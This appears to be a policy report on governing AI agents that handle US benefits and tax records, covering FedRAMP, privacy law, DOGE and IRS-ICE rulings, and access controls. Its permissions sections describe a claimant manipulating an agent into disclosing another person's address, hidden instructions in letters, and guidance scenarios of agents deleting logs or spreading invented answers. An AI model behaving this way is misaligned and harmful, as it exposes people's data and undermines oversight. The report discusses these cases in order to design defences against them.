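Paperwork goes out of date. If an engineer accidentally makes a storage folder public the day after a yearly assessment, the next assessor may not find it for 12 months, while an hourly check could find it the same day. Documents can also describe arrangements that don't work. In 2025, FedRAMP sent certified companies messages about an emergency directive on Cisco network devices. It later admitted that the messages "systematically failed" to reach them because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP now sends test messages every quarter, which can reveal failures that reading a contact list would miss.

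But an automated check measures only what its author chose to measure. Under the 2026 rules, companies largely define and justify their own security methods, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. If the hourly storage check skips the backups, it will report success even if they are unencrypted. Someone independent has to examine the check itself, but in the second pilot FedRAMP found that assessors were unclear how deep and broad their testing should be. Some indicators are barely suited to automation, such as one that requires a company to demonstrate that its executives support its security goals.

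FedRAMP's published pilot results give the number of submissions and approvals, but don't compare how many weaknesses each route found or missed. Automated evidence is probably stronger for facts that a program can inspect directly, such as encryption, network settings and unused accounts. The case for automated evidence is much weaker for anything that needs judgement. Automated checks also aren't compulsory below Class C.

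### Does faster review mean weaker scrutiny?

Speed alone is poor evidence of carelessness. During 2025, FedRAMP also cut its review of packages submitted through the older route to less than 30 days, so much of the earlier delay was probably queueing. It had approved fewer than half of the first pilot's submissions by the end of that phase. It is harder to judge whether FedRAMP has enough reviewers. FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) advertised jobs for cloud security engineers that May, which shows that the programme was hiring but not whether its staff could keep up with applications.

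Independence is a more serious concern. FedRAMP planned to assess the three priority AI services itself, which it had never done before, and then decide whether to certify them, while the White House budget office expected agencies to adopt such tools quickly. Perplexity's October certification should be more reliable than its February one, because the full Class C rules require a separate assessor.

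A faster central review also depends on agencies doing their part properly. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* states that the programme is not an oversight or enforcement body. It also points to a March 2026 report from the council of federal inspectors general that highlights many failures by agencies to meet their responsibilities for cloud services. If an agency treats a certification as full approval, nobody checks the items in the right-hand column of the table above.

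### What a model does with data it may see

None of the 46 indicators mentions AI, and none tests what a model does with data it has permission to read. The closest ones require companies to limit the permissions of programs as well as people, and to log and review activity.

The service could pass all 46 indicators and the agency could still disclose confidential information. Suppose the benefits agent opens the right claimant's file and drafts an explanation of her new payment, but includes her former partner's new address, which he had given the agency in confidence. This could happen even though the agent had permission to read the file, the company encrypted the data, and the logs recorded everything.

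One indicator does require automated testing of changes to the service, which could include a new model version. But the company could meet this requirement by confirming that the new version answers requests, without testing how it handles hostile letters.

GovRAMP, a similar programme for state and local governments, has partly filled this gap. GovRAMP's *AI Security Task Force* offers governments a list of questions about how a service uses their data and who controls its features. It also includes a form on which companies disclose their AI functions and known risks. The benefits agency could use both, but the answers would be the company's own account, not test results.

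It is reasonable for FedRAMP not to require companies to test the benefits agent, because the agency hasn't built it yet and a model's behaviour depends partly on the instructions, tools and data the agency gives it. But a company can run standard manipulation tests on each new model version. If FedRAMP required those results in the package, agencies wouldn't each have to demonstrate a need to see them.

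## Purpose limits, data minimisation and impact assessments

A secure system can still use people's records unlawfully. In the earlier example of the former partner's address, every security control worked, but the agent still disclosed the address, which it never needed to read. Before anyone sets the agent's permissions, the benefits agency's lawyers and privacy officials have to decide whether the agency may use these records for this purpose. They also have to apply data minimisation, the rule that an organisation may collect, use or share only the data it needs for a stated purpose.

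### What the Privacy Act allows

The main US law on federal records about people is the Privacy Act of 1974. Congress passed it after finding that computers had "magnified the harm to individual privacy", a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)*. The act protects citizens and permanent residents, and it applies where an agency looks up records by name, number or another identifier. Four of its rules matter most for an agent:

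- An agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order.
- It may not disclose a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers the agency's own officers and employees who need the record for their duties. Another covers a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the data.
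- It must publish a notice describing each set of records, the people in it and the routine uses. The public gets 30 days to comment on a new routine use.
- If it compares databases by computer to check who qualifies for benefits, it normally needs a written matching agreement that states the purpose and the legal authority.

Reading a claimant's file to adjust her payment fits the purpose for which the agency holds it. The income check is harder to justify. An agency making 1,600 lookups a day would have a weak argument that looking up one person at a time isn't a matching programme.

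Under the matching rules, before the agency cuts a payment because of a match, someone must normally verify the information independently, and the claimant must get notice and a chance to respond. The claimant has 30 days to respond unless the programme's own rules set a different period. An agent that lowered a payment immediately after finding a discrepancy would break these rules even if its figures were correct.

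The routine-use exception is the act's weakest point. Experts consulted for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that agencies have wide discretion to define routine uses and could rely on them to feed data into AI more extensively than Congress intended. The public notice offers some protection, but only if somebody reads it and objects.

### Stricter rules for tax data

Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns and the information the IRS draws from them confidential unless Congress has written an exception. Each exception specifies who may receive the data, for what purpose and on what conditions. The benefits agency would need an exception that covers its own programme, and another if it later wanted the agent to use the same figures to look for fraud in a housing programme.

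An agency that receives tax data must also follow IRS Publication 1075, which sets the security rules. The IRS reviews the agency's safeguards and lists any failings. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the inspector general for the US tax system, the agency must then file a plan every six months. The plan must address each failing, give a completion date and include evidence that the agency has fixed the serious ones.

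Under these rules, a tax figure remains protected after an agent copies it into a draft or a log. Only some exceptions let an agency share tax data with contractors, such as the company that runs the model. Lawyers need to settle whether the agency's exception does so before engineers connect the agent to the data.

### Privacy impact assessments

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information. The agency writes the assessment itself, explaining what information the system collects and why, who receives it, and how the agency protects it. No outside regulator has to approve the assessment.

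A conventional assessment could describe the benefits agent accurately but miss its main risks. It might list "case file" as the input and "proposed payment" as the output, and leave out what the model could infer from the file. For example, a clinic's address on a letter may reveal a diagnosis that the claimant never reported.

GAO found in March 2026 that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had given agencies too little help with the privacy risks of AI. GAO's panel of 12 experts identified ten such risks, including using data for new purposes and combining harmless details into a revealing profile. OMB's AI guidance did not specify which privacy risks agencies should consider. GAO also compared the guidance with ten practical challenges and judged that it fully addressed two: staff skills and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections in place. It partly addressed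 the other eight, including how to adapt privacy impact assessments to AI.

GAO compared documents with a list of expert concerns and did not measure whether agencies' assessments had failed to protect anyone. The gap still matters because an agency that has never deployed an agent may not know what to look for. OMB did not comment on the draft, and in April 2026 GAO still listed both of its recommendations as open.

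### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has similar principles but applies them to companies as well as public bodies. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes, must not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes, and must limit it to what they require. Article 25 requires organisations to build these principles into their systems, with default settings that expose no more data than necessary. If the benefits agency were in the EU, it couldn't give the agent access to the whole case file and rely on an instruction to ignore most of it.

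Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. An agent working on medical evidence and payments for 4 million claimants would almost certainly need one. The agency would have to describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to claimants and set out its safeguards. If a high risk remained, the agency would have to consult the data protection regulator before starting, and the regulator could forbid the project. A US agency that completes a privacy impact assessment faces no comparable outside check.

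Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. National law can authorise such decisions with suitable safeguards. An agent that changed payments itself would clearly fall under the article, but one that only drafts changes may too. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. If caseworkers accept nearly every draft, a claimant could make the same argument about the benefits agent.

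The UK has relaxed its version of this rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions if people can get a human to intervene and can challenge the result, but it sets tighter limits on decisions that use health data or other sensitive information.

### What the benefits agent needs to see

A new job, a new partner and a child leaving home each require different data. Suppose a claimant reports a new job. A reasonable starting point would be:

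| Data | What the agent retrieves | What the agency keeps from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's message | All of it, because the relevant part could be anywhere | A link to the message in the case file |
| Identity | Case number | Case number |
| Household | Number of adults and children | Nothing, unless it affects the new payment |
| Income | Stated pay and the payslip | The figures used in the draft |
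| Tax data | Whether the stated job is consistent with the tax record | The figures compared, in a restricted log |
| Medical evidence | None | Nothing |
| Bank details | None | Nothing |
| Former partner's address | None | Nothing |

A separate program makes the tax comparison and gives the agent only the answer. If the answer is no, a caseworker opens the tax record. The agent never receives the former partner's address, so it can't disclose it. These limits depend on software outside the model, which the next section covers.

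Everything the agent retrieves goes into the model's context, the text it works from while handling a case. The agency should clear the context after each report. Otherwise one claimant's payslip could influence, or appear in, the next claimant's draft.

Logs create a conflict between minimisation and accountability. The assessor in the earlier example objected because nobody could reconstruct a payment without the tax figures behind it. Deleting those figures would protect privacy but make appeals harder, while copying the full tax record into every log would create a second tax database. The best compromise is probably to record only the figures compared and let only appeals staff and auditors open them. If staff can search the log by claimant, it is likely to count as a set of records under the Privacy Act and need its own public notice.

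Some agents keep notes from one task to use in later ones, which is riskier. A note that a certain form is often missing a page would be useful, but a note that a claimant "often reports changes late" is a new record about her. She doesn't know it exists and can't correct it, yet it may affect how the agent treats her next report. The agency should switch off memory about individuals and have staff approve any notes about procedure.

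Some AI companies also temporarily store what customers send and what the model returns, so they can investigate misuse. OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), is the main US policy on agencies' use of AI. It tells agencies to consider contract terms that stop suppliers from using federal data to train commercial products without express permission. A ban on training doesn't by itself ban storage, so the contract also needs to limit how long the company may keep data, preferably with no retention of tax data.

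Too little data can also harm people. An agent that can't see an earlier report about a disabled child may propose a payment that is too low. GAO's experts warned that removing data can substantially reduce an AI system's performance. The agency can measure the effect by running the agent on past cases with and without each field. If removing the medical evidence doesn't change how the agent handles reports of new jobs, the agent doesn't need it in those cases.

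### Employee, contractor or tool?

The Privacy Act's exception for internal access covers "officers and employees" who need the record. An AI agent is neither, and no US court appears to have decided how the exception applies to AI agents.

The most natural reading is that the agent is a tool. A caseworker who needs a file may use software to open it, so the need is hers and extends only to her cases. This reading works well for an agent that prepares a draft for a named caseworker, but badly for one that searches 4 million files overnight, because no employee will look at most of the files and nobody has a specific duty that requires each one.

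Treating the agent as an employee would make approval easier, because the agency could give it a broad job description and claim that it needs every record the job might involve. But the act relies partly on criminal penalties for officials who knowingly disclose records unlawfully, and nobody can prosecute an agent.

The company that runs the model is a more plausible contractor. The act covers contractors that operate a set of records for an agency, but a company that only processes each case and then deletes it might dispute that it operates one. The contract should therefore impose the same duties on the company explicitly. Inside the agency, officials should write down the need for each type of task and name an employee responsible for it.

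### The rulings on DOGE's access

The lawsuits over DOGE are the closest recent test of what "need" means, although they concern access by people, not software. Unions and a retirees' group sued over access to Social Security data in February 2025. In April a Maryland judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. MeriTalk reports that the injunction limited DOGE staff to anonymised data and required training and vetting first.

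The Fourth Circuit appeals court at first left the order in place. Judge King wrote that the record showed "no need for such access", which was wider than that of all but a few of the agency's most trusted employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions*.

The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in June 2025. Its unsigned order let the agency give DOGE's team access so that its members could do their work. Three justices objected. The court did not rule on whether the access complied with the Privacy Act or explain why the staff needed identifiable records.

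On 10 April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit cancelled the injunction because the challengers had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without early relief, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The court based this on the evidence from when the judge issued the injunction, long before the government's January 2026 corrections revealed data sharing through an unapproved server. The case is still open, and the Maryland judge has refused to withdraw an order for evidence on whether DOGE ignored her restrictions, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

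Rulings on personnel records show how much the stage of a case matters. In August 2025, a Fourth Circuit panel sided with the government over DOGE's access at the Treasury, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Education Week (2025) reported that the majority considered the case "exceedingly similar" to the Social Security one. In October 2026, in a separate case, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE broad access to personnel files. The files covered tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers, according to *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026) by the Democracy Defenders Fund, which is on the plaintiffs' side.

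A judge's ruling that OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data came about 21 months after DOGE was created, and it can't undo what people learned from reading the records. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs still want DOGE staff to delete any copies they hold. The government argues that no further relief is necessary, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026).

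The courts have also disagreed about combining databases. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) expanded SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, into a broader citizenship check that draws on Social Security data. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a lower court's ruling against the system, noting that the government had raised its central Social Security Act arguments only after losing (*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, 2026). The Supreme Court then allowed the system to resume before the midterm elections, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*.

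The Supreme Court's 2025 order let particular people work while a lawsuit continued, so an official should not treat it as permission to give an agent an entire database. The benefits agency would still have to justify the access if a court later examined it in full.

### How the IRS sent 47,000 addresses to immigration enforcement

In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could request the addresses of people under criminal investigation. In June, ICE asked for about 1.28 million. The IRS wrote an automated process to match the records, and by August the agency had sent ICE 47,289 addresses. The process was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but an agent could fail in the same way.

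Section 6103 required ICE to supply each taxpayer's name and address. The software checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, the length of a US postcode. TIGTA found that it accepted "99999", five-digit house numbers and entries stating that the person had failed to provide an address. It could also reject a genuine match because one agency wrote "AVE" and the other "AVENUE".

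For 42,695 of the addresses ICE supplied, the IRS matched a name and taxpayer number but never compared the address with its own records. On 26 February 2026, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", as quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Says IRS ‘Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times’*. The IRS estimated that ICE had supplied incomplete or insufficient addresses in less than 5% of all cases, or fewer than about 2,400. The judge's figure is higher because she counted every disclosure made without the required check, including those where the address would have passed.

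ICE's safeguards were also in doubt. The IRS had a working procedure for finding weaknesses at ICE, but TIGTA found that the IRS sent the data before ICE had fixed problems from a November 2023 security review. ICE had missed three deadlines in a row for its six-monthly plan. The plan it filed in July 2025 had no completion dates, and by May 2026 it had not supplied the next one.

On 24 February 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that section 6103 probably allows the IRS to give ICE addresses after a valid request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). But in September the same court upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had used. The procedure did not require a real address. It also did not limit the data to officials "personally and directly engaged" in each investigation, since a single ICE employee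 had received all the responses.

Judge Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). A Massachusetts court has separately barred ICE and DHS from using the addresses, and the government has appealed.

An AI agent would probably have recognised that "failed to provide" is not an address. It would also have matched "AVE" with "AVENUE", and so might have disclosed many more records. Better matching would not have fixed the problem of the single recipient. The benefits agency should list each legal condition for using tax data and record how the system checks it. If the check is only a rough substitute for the condition, as a five-digit number is for an address, the agency shouldn't automate that step.

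### Harm without a security breach

Two older cases show how a government can seriously harm people with data that no intruder has touched. Neither involved an AI agent.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax data often showed only a yearly total, so the scheme divided that total by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. The calculation attributed A$1,000 of earnings to her in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden half her income.

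The scheme then expected people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The debts would still have been wrong even if the tax data had been accurate, encrypted and open only to authorised staff. The US rule on verifying a match before cutting benefits addresses this kind of error, provided the person verifying it looks at evidence other than the match.

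In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, often demanding that they repay the full amount because of small errors in their paperwork. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff reviewed the applications with high scores, but the model affected who came under suspicion. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

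The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held dual nationality data on about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014. Data minimisation would have removed this field, which the tax authority had no reason to keep, but would not have changed the harsh repayment rules, which caused much of the harm.

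### Assessing the effects on people

Several governments now require agencies to assess AI's effects before using it. In the US, Office of Management and Budget memo M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, and it presumes that AI used to decide whether someone remains eligible for benefits is high-impact. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

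For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. It must also provide human oversight, a way to appeal where appropriate and a way to give feedback. The impact assessment covers the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. An honest assessment of data quality would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must comment, and then a named official signs to accept the risk.

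An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, but the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. Since most federal AI agents are pilots or plans, this exemption may matter more at present than the waivers.

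The largest gap is still that a use counts as high-impact only if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. In an August 2026 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director explained how his office interprets that phrase (Kupor, 2026). If an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion from it, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis, even if the AI summarised the file. If officials merely approve the output in practice, the use is high-impact. The memo covers only hiring, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

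This reading is sensible, but it depends on how much time officials have. Suppose the benefits agency assigns 20 caseworkers to its 1,600 daily drafts. Each caseworker has 80 to review, which leaves six minutes per draft in an eight-hour day with no breaks. Some reports of a new job may take less time, but a disputed separation would take far longer. If the caseworkers can't read the files, the agency should classify the agent as high-impact under OPM's test.

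Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but warned that an influential tool could still fall outside the safeguards. He said in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that summaries and recommendations would probably strongly influence who gets a job. His argument is also the stronger one when agents handle benefits, because an agency has to classify its agent before it knows how carefully caseworkers will review the drafts.

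Canada avoids much of this dispute because its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. Before launch, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has about 100 questions on the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards. The score places the system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. At the top two, a human must make the final decision. Departments must publish the results, but they answer the questions themselves and may underestimate the harm.

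Under the EU's AI Act, AI systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The supplier of such a system will have to manage its risks, test it and design it for human oversight. A public body will have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, so the drafting agent would probably still be covered.

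These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An EU agency that launches a benefits agent in early 2027 will still need a GDPR impact assessment, but the AI Act won't yet require a fundamental rights impact assessment.

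## Identity and permissions for an agent

Once the lawyers have decided which records the benefits agent may use, engineers have to block its access to the rest. The limit belongs in the software between the model and the records, because that software can refuse a forbidden request regardless of why the model made it.

### How a database answers a request

Access-control software needs four facts before it releases or changes a record: who is making the request, which record it concerns, what action is requested, and in what circumstances. When a caseworker signs in with a password and a smart card, the software confirms who she is (authentication). When she clicks on a file, the software compares her request with the agency's rules and allows or refuses it (authorisation).

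The simplest rules depend on a person's job. Under role-based access control, the agency defines a role such as "caseworker", lists what the role permits and assigns people to it. This is easy to manage because adding a new caseworker takes only one entry. But it is crude, because a role that permits opening case files often permits opening all 4 million of them, including those of the caseworker's neighbours.

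Attribute-based access control takes more of the situation into account. The agency could write a rule that a caseworker may open a file only if she is responsible for it, the claimant has an open report, and she is using an agency computer. But somebody has to keep the information the rule checks correct. If a case moves to a colleague and nobody updates the system, the old caseworker can still open the file and the new one can't.

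Broad roles are more tolerable for people than for agents because people open files slowly. A caseworker who opened 80 files a day would need 200 years to get through 4 million, while an agent opening ten files a second would need less than five days.

Agencies are supposed to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the permissions that its task requires. In practice they often give staff broader permissions than a task requires, because staff work varies and wrongly blocking a caseworker wastes time. The agency can be much stricter with the benefits agent, because the agent handles only a few kinds of report and each needs a known set of data.

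### The confused deputy

An agent can release the wrong record even when the access rules work as written. Suppose a claimant wants her former partner's new address, which the agency's website won't show her. She reports a new job, adds that his case is linked to hers, and asks the agency to confirm the address it holds for him. If the agent's account can open any file, the agent may look up his address and include it in the reply. The database allows the lookup because the account has permission.

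Security specialists call the agent in this example a confused deputy: a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The claimant hasn't broken into anything, and the agent hasn't exceeded its permissions. A caseworker could fall for the same story, but the claimant can test 50 versions of it on the agent in an afternoon, which wouldn't be possible with a caseworker. The next section covers how often such tricks work.

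To prevent this, the software has to check both who the agent is acting for and which program is making the request. Whether it can do so depends on the identity the agent uses.

### Whose name is on the request?

The quickest way to give an agent access to records is to let it sign in as a caseworker. NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws on public comments about agents, describes it as common for people to share their own passwords and work accounts with agents. The agent can then do everything the caseworker can, and the log records its actions as hers, even if it opens 4,000 files overnight.

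GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports that in early 2025 a member of the Treasury's DOGE team had "over the shoulder" access to federal payment systems, meaning that staff signed in and showed him whatever data he asked for. Because the logs did not link what he viewed to him, officials couldn't give GAO a full list of the systems he had seen. Officials would have the same problem with an agent that used someone else's account.

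If the agent has its own account, the log records which actions it took, and the agency can shut off its access without locking out a caseworker. However, the log doesn't record whom the agent was working for. Because the next report could come from any claimant, engineers are also tempted to let the account open every file, which recreates the confused deputy problem.

With delegated authority, each request includes the names of both the agent and the caseworker. The software allows an action only if both have permission to take it.

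| | Borrowed identity | Own identity | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | Caseworker | Agent | Both |
| Files within reach | All those the caseworker can open | All those the agent's account can open | Only those that both can open |
| Effect of switching it off | Locks out the caseworker too | Stops the agent | Stops one task or the whole agent |

NIST favours giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them. Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard many apps use to request access to a user's calendar in another app, lets a program receive limited permissions without the user's password.

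Delegation alone wouldn't stop the claimant from looking for her former partner. If the caseworker and the agent are both entitled to open his file, the request passes. The permission therefore has to specify the case as well as the caseworker and the agent.

### Permissions for one report of a new job

For the benefits agent, the process could work like this (the time limit is illustrative):

1. A claimant signs in and reports a new job. The case system opens a case and gives it to a named caseworker.
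2. A separate service issues a credential, which is a digital pass. It names the agent, the caseworker and the case, lists the data needed for a new job, and expires after 15 minutes.
3. The software around the model holds the credential. The model never sees it, so nobody can trick the model into revealing it.
4. Whenever the model asks for data or proposes an action, a gateway compares the request with the credential before passing it on.
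5. The agent reads through one account and writes through another. The reading account can't change anything. The writing account can add a draft to the case, but can't open files or alter payments.
6. The credential stops working as soon as the agent saves its draft.

The gateway would then answer requests as follows:

| The agent tries to | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the payslip in this case | Yes | It is on the list for a new job |
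| Read medical evidence in this case | No | It is not on the list |
| Open the former partner's file | No | It belongs to another case |
| Check the job against the tax record | Yes | A separate program returns only "consistent" or "not consistent" |
| Save a draft | Yes | The task allows one draft |
| Change the payment | No | Neither of the agent's accounts can do it |
| Carry on after 20 minutes | No | The credential has expired |
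| Start a 1,601st case that day | No | A supervisor must first raise the limit |

The Treasury already separates duties in a similar way for people. In its Secure Payment System, one official enters a batch of payments and another examines and approves it, according to the Treasury inspector general's report *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls* (2026). Here, the agent would write the draft and the caseworker would examine and approve it.

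Filtering by field is easy when each piece of data is stored separately, but much harder with a scanned letter, which may mention a new job and a cancer diagnosis in the same paragraph.

### What a daily limit changes

An agent with a general account can reach 4 million claimants' records on its first day. Limiting it to 1,600 cases, one per claimant, cuts that number by a factor of 2,500.

A daily limit helps less the longer a problem goes unnoticed. After five working days, the agent could have exposed 8,000 claimants. After a year, it could have exposed 400,000 if every report came from a different person, which is only a tenfold reduction. The limit mainly gives people more time to catch a problem, so someone has to check the logs.

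A limit alone would also let an attacker choose the 1,600 most valuable files, such as those of judges or people hiding from a violent partner. Tying each credential to a case prevents this, unless the attacker can open a case in someone else's name. The agent's security therefore also depends on the checks on claimants who sign in to the website.

The agency needs to be able to raise the limit in busy periods. If 2,400 reports arrive on a day in January, a fixed limit leaves 800 claimants waiting. Raising it to 2,400 still gives a reduction of about 1,700-fold, so the exact number matters less than requiring a person to approve the increase.

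The agent can still make mistakes within these permissions. If it misreads a payslip, it will write an incorrect draft for a case it is allowed to work on. A claimant could also hide an instruction in her letter telling the agent to increase her payment. To follow it, the agent would need only access to her file and permission to write a draft, and it already has both.

Treasury's payment systems have the same weakness in identifying people. Treasury OIG asked for a search of two months of payments and found more than 560,000, worth about $23 billion, with clearly invalid taxpayer numbers. A number with nine identical digits would count as invalid. The auditors couldn't tell how many of the payments were improper, and some may have been legitimate. The main domestic payment system accepted payments only through an approval process, but it had no check to reject invalid numbers.

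Data can also leave through a permitted route. If the agent can send emails or browse the web, it can pass on anything it has read, so the benefits agency should give it neither ability. The gateway and the credential service need strong protection too, because anyone who controls them can grant access to everything. Some AI agents have got past access controls, in incidents covered later.

### The joint guidance on agents

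The most detailed official advice on these permissions is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. The US cyber security agency CISA and the National Security Agency co-wrote it, along with the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. It divides the risks into five types and illustrates each with an invented scenario:

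- **Privilege risks:** An agent has more access than it needs. In the example, a procurement agent can reach financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because they show a trusted account.
- **Design and configuration risks:** An organisation connects or configures the agent badly. A customer support agent has its permissions checked only at start-up. After an attacker compromises its scheduling tool, the agent keeps using the old approval to reach sensitive account functions.
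- **Behaviour risks:** The agent does something harmful that its permissions allow. Someone outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them. An agent could also cause harm without an attacker, for instance by disabling security updates because its goal is to avoid restarts.
- **Structural risks:** Connected agents spread each other's failures. One agent invents an answer, others accept it as true, and one of them then picks a malicious tool that compromises another agent.
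- **Accountability risks:** Nobody can establish what went wrong. Several agents contribute to a payment, each keeps partial logs, and investigators can't identify the decision that caused the error.

The types overlap. The agent that deleted the firewall logs behaved badly, but it could delete them only because it had write access across the file system. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in at least the first three scenarios.

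Much of the guidance's advice on permissions matches the design for the benefits agent. The guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and limiting its access to only the resources, operations and times it needs. A central service should check every request, and credentials should expire when the job ends. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential only when it needs one.

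The benefits agency should keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and block any that are unregistered. An agent must not be able to change its own permissions. It also should not have write access to its logs, since it could then erase the evidence of a mistake.

The guidance lists more than 100 practices but doesn't rank them or measure how much each one reduces harm. Some are much easier to apply than others. An engineer can show in a few minutes that an expired credential no longer works. Another recommendation, to give agents "trust scores" and lower them after unusual behaviour, first requires a reliable way to recognise such behaviour. An agency with a small security team should start with the limits it can test directly.

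### Should agents do sensitive work at all?

The guidance goes beyond limiting permissions and says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The benefits agent would meet neither condition, because it would read payslips and propose changes to people's income. The IRS fraud pilot described earlier would not qualify either.

Other parts of the document are less absolute. They describe a way to approve high-stakes actions that requires agreement between several agents and a human decision. The conclusion advises organisations to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors therefore seem to want a cautious default for now, although the sentence has no time limit.

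Agencies have a serious argument for going beyond that default. Most of the useful work at a tax or benefits agency involves sensitive records, and an agent limited to tasks such as booking meeting rooms doesn't help a claimant whose report has waited six weeks. Staff shortages strengthen the argument. According to *Snapshot Report*, an account of the IRS workforce in January 2026, 31,273 employees had left or accepted an offer to leave over the previous year, about 30% of the total, while the agency had hired only about 2,000. Delays also harm people, but a security assessment of the agent doesn't cover them.

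A shortage of staff doesn't prove that an agent would do the work well, and it leaves fewer people to check drafts, read logs and remove old accounts. An agency that has lost many experienced employees may have a greater need for agents but be less able to supervise them.

Simplifying or eliminating a repetitive process may be safer than giving it to an agent, and the guidance recommends considering this. For reports of a new job, the benefits agency could replace the free-text message with a form that asks for the employer, hours and pay. Ordinary software could then calculate many of the new payments, leaving the agent to handle only unusual reports.

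The ban on sensitive work is probably too broad as a permanent rule, because it treats a drafting agent with access to one open case much like an agent that searches 4 million files and changes payments. It is a sensible starting point for an agency that can't yet enforce those differences in access. An authorising official who approves an agent for sensitive work should explain in the written decision why the simpler options weren't enough and which limits make the remaining risk acceptable.

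### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. One suggested use is agents that analyse security information and then recommend or take action, which the paper notes is riskier because the data is sensitive. Three months later, the joint guidance advised against using agents for this kind of sensitive work.

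The paper raises several questions that a benefits agency would also have to answer, such as how to apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do. The benefits agent avoids much of this difficulty because its task is narrow. The needs of a general research agent would be harder to predict, since each document might lead it to another database.

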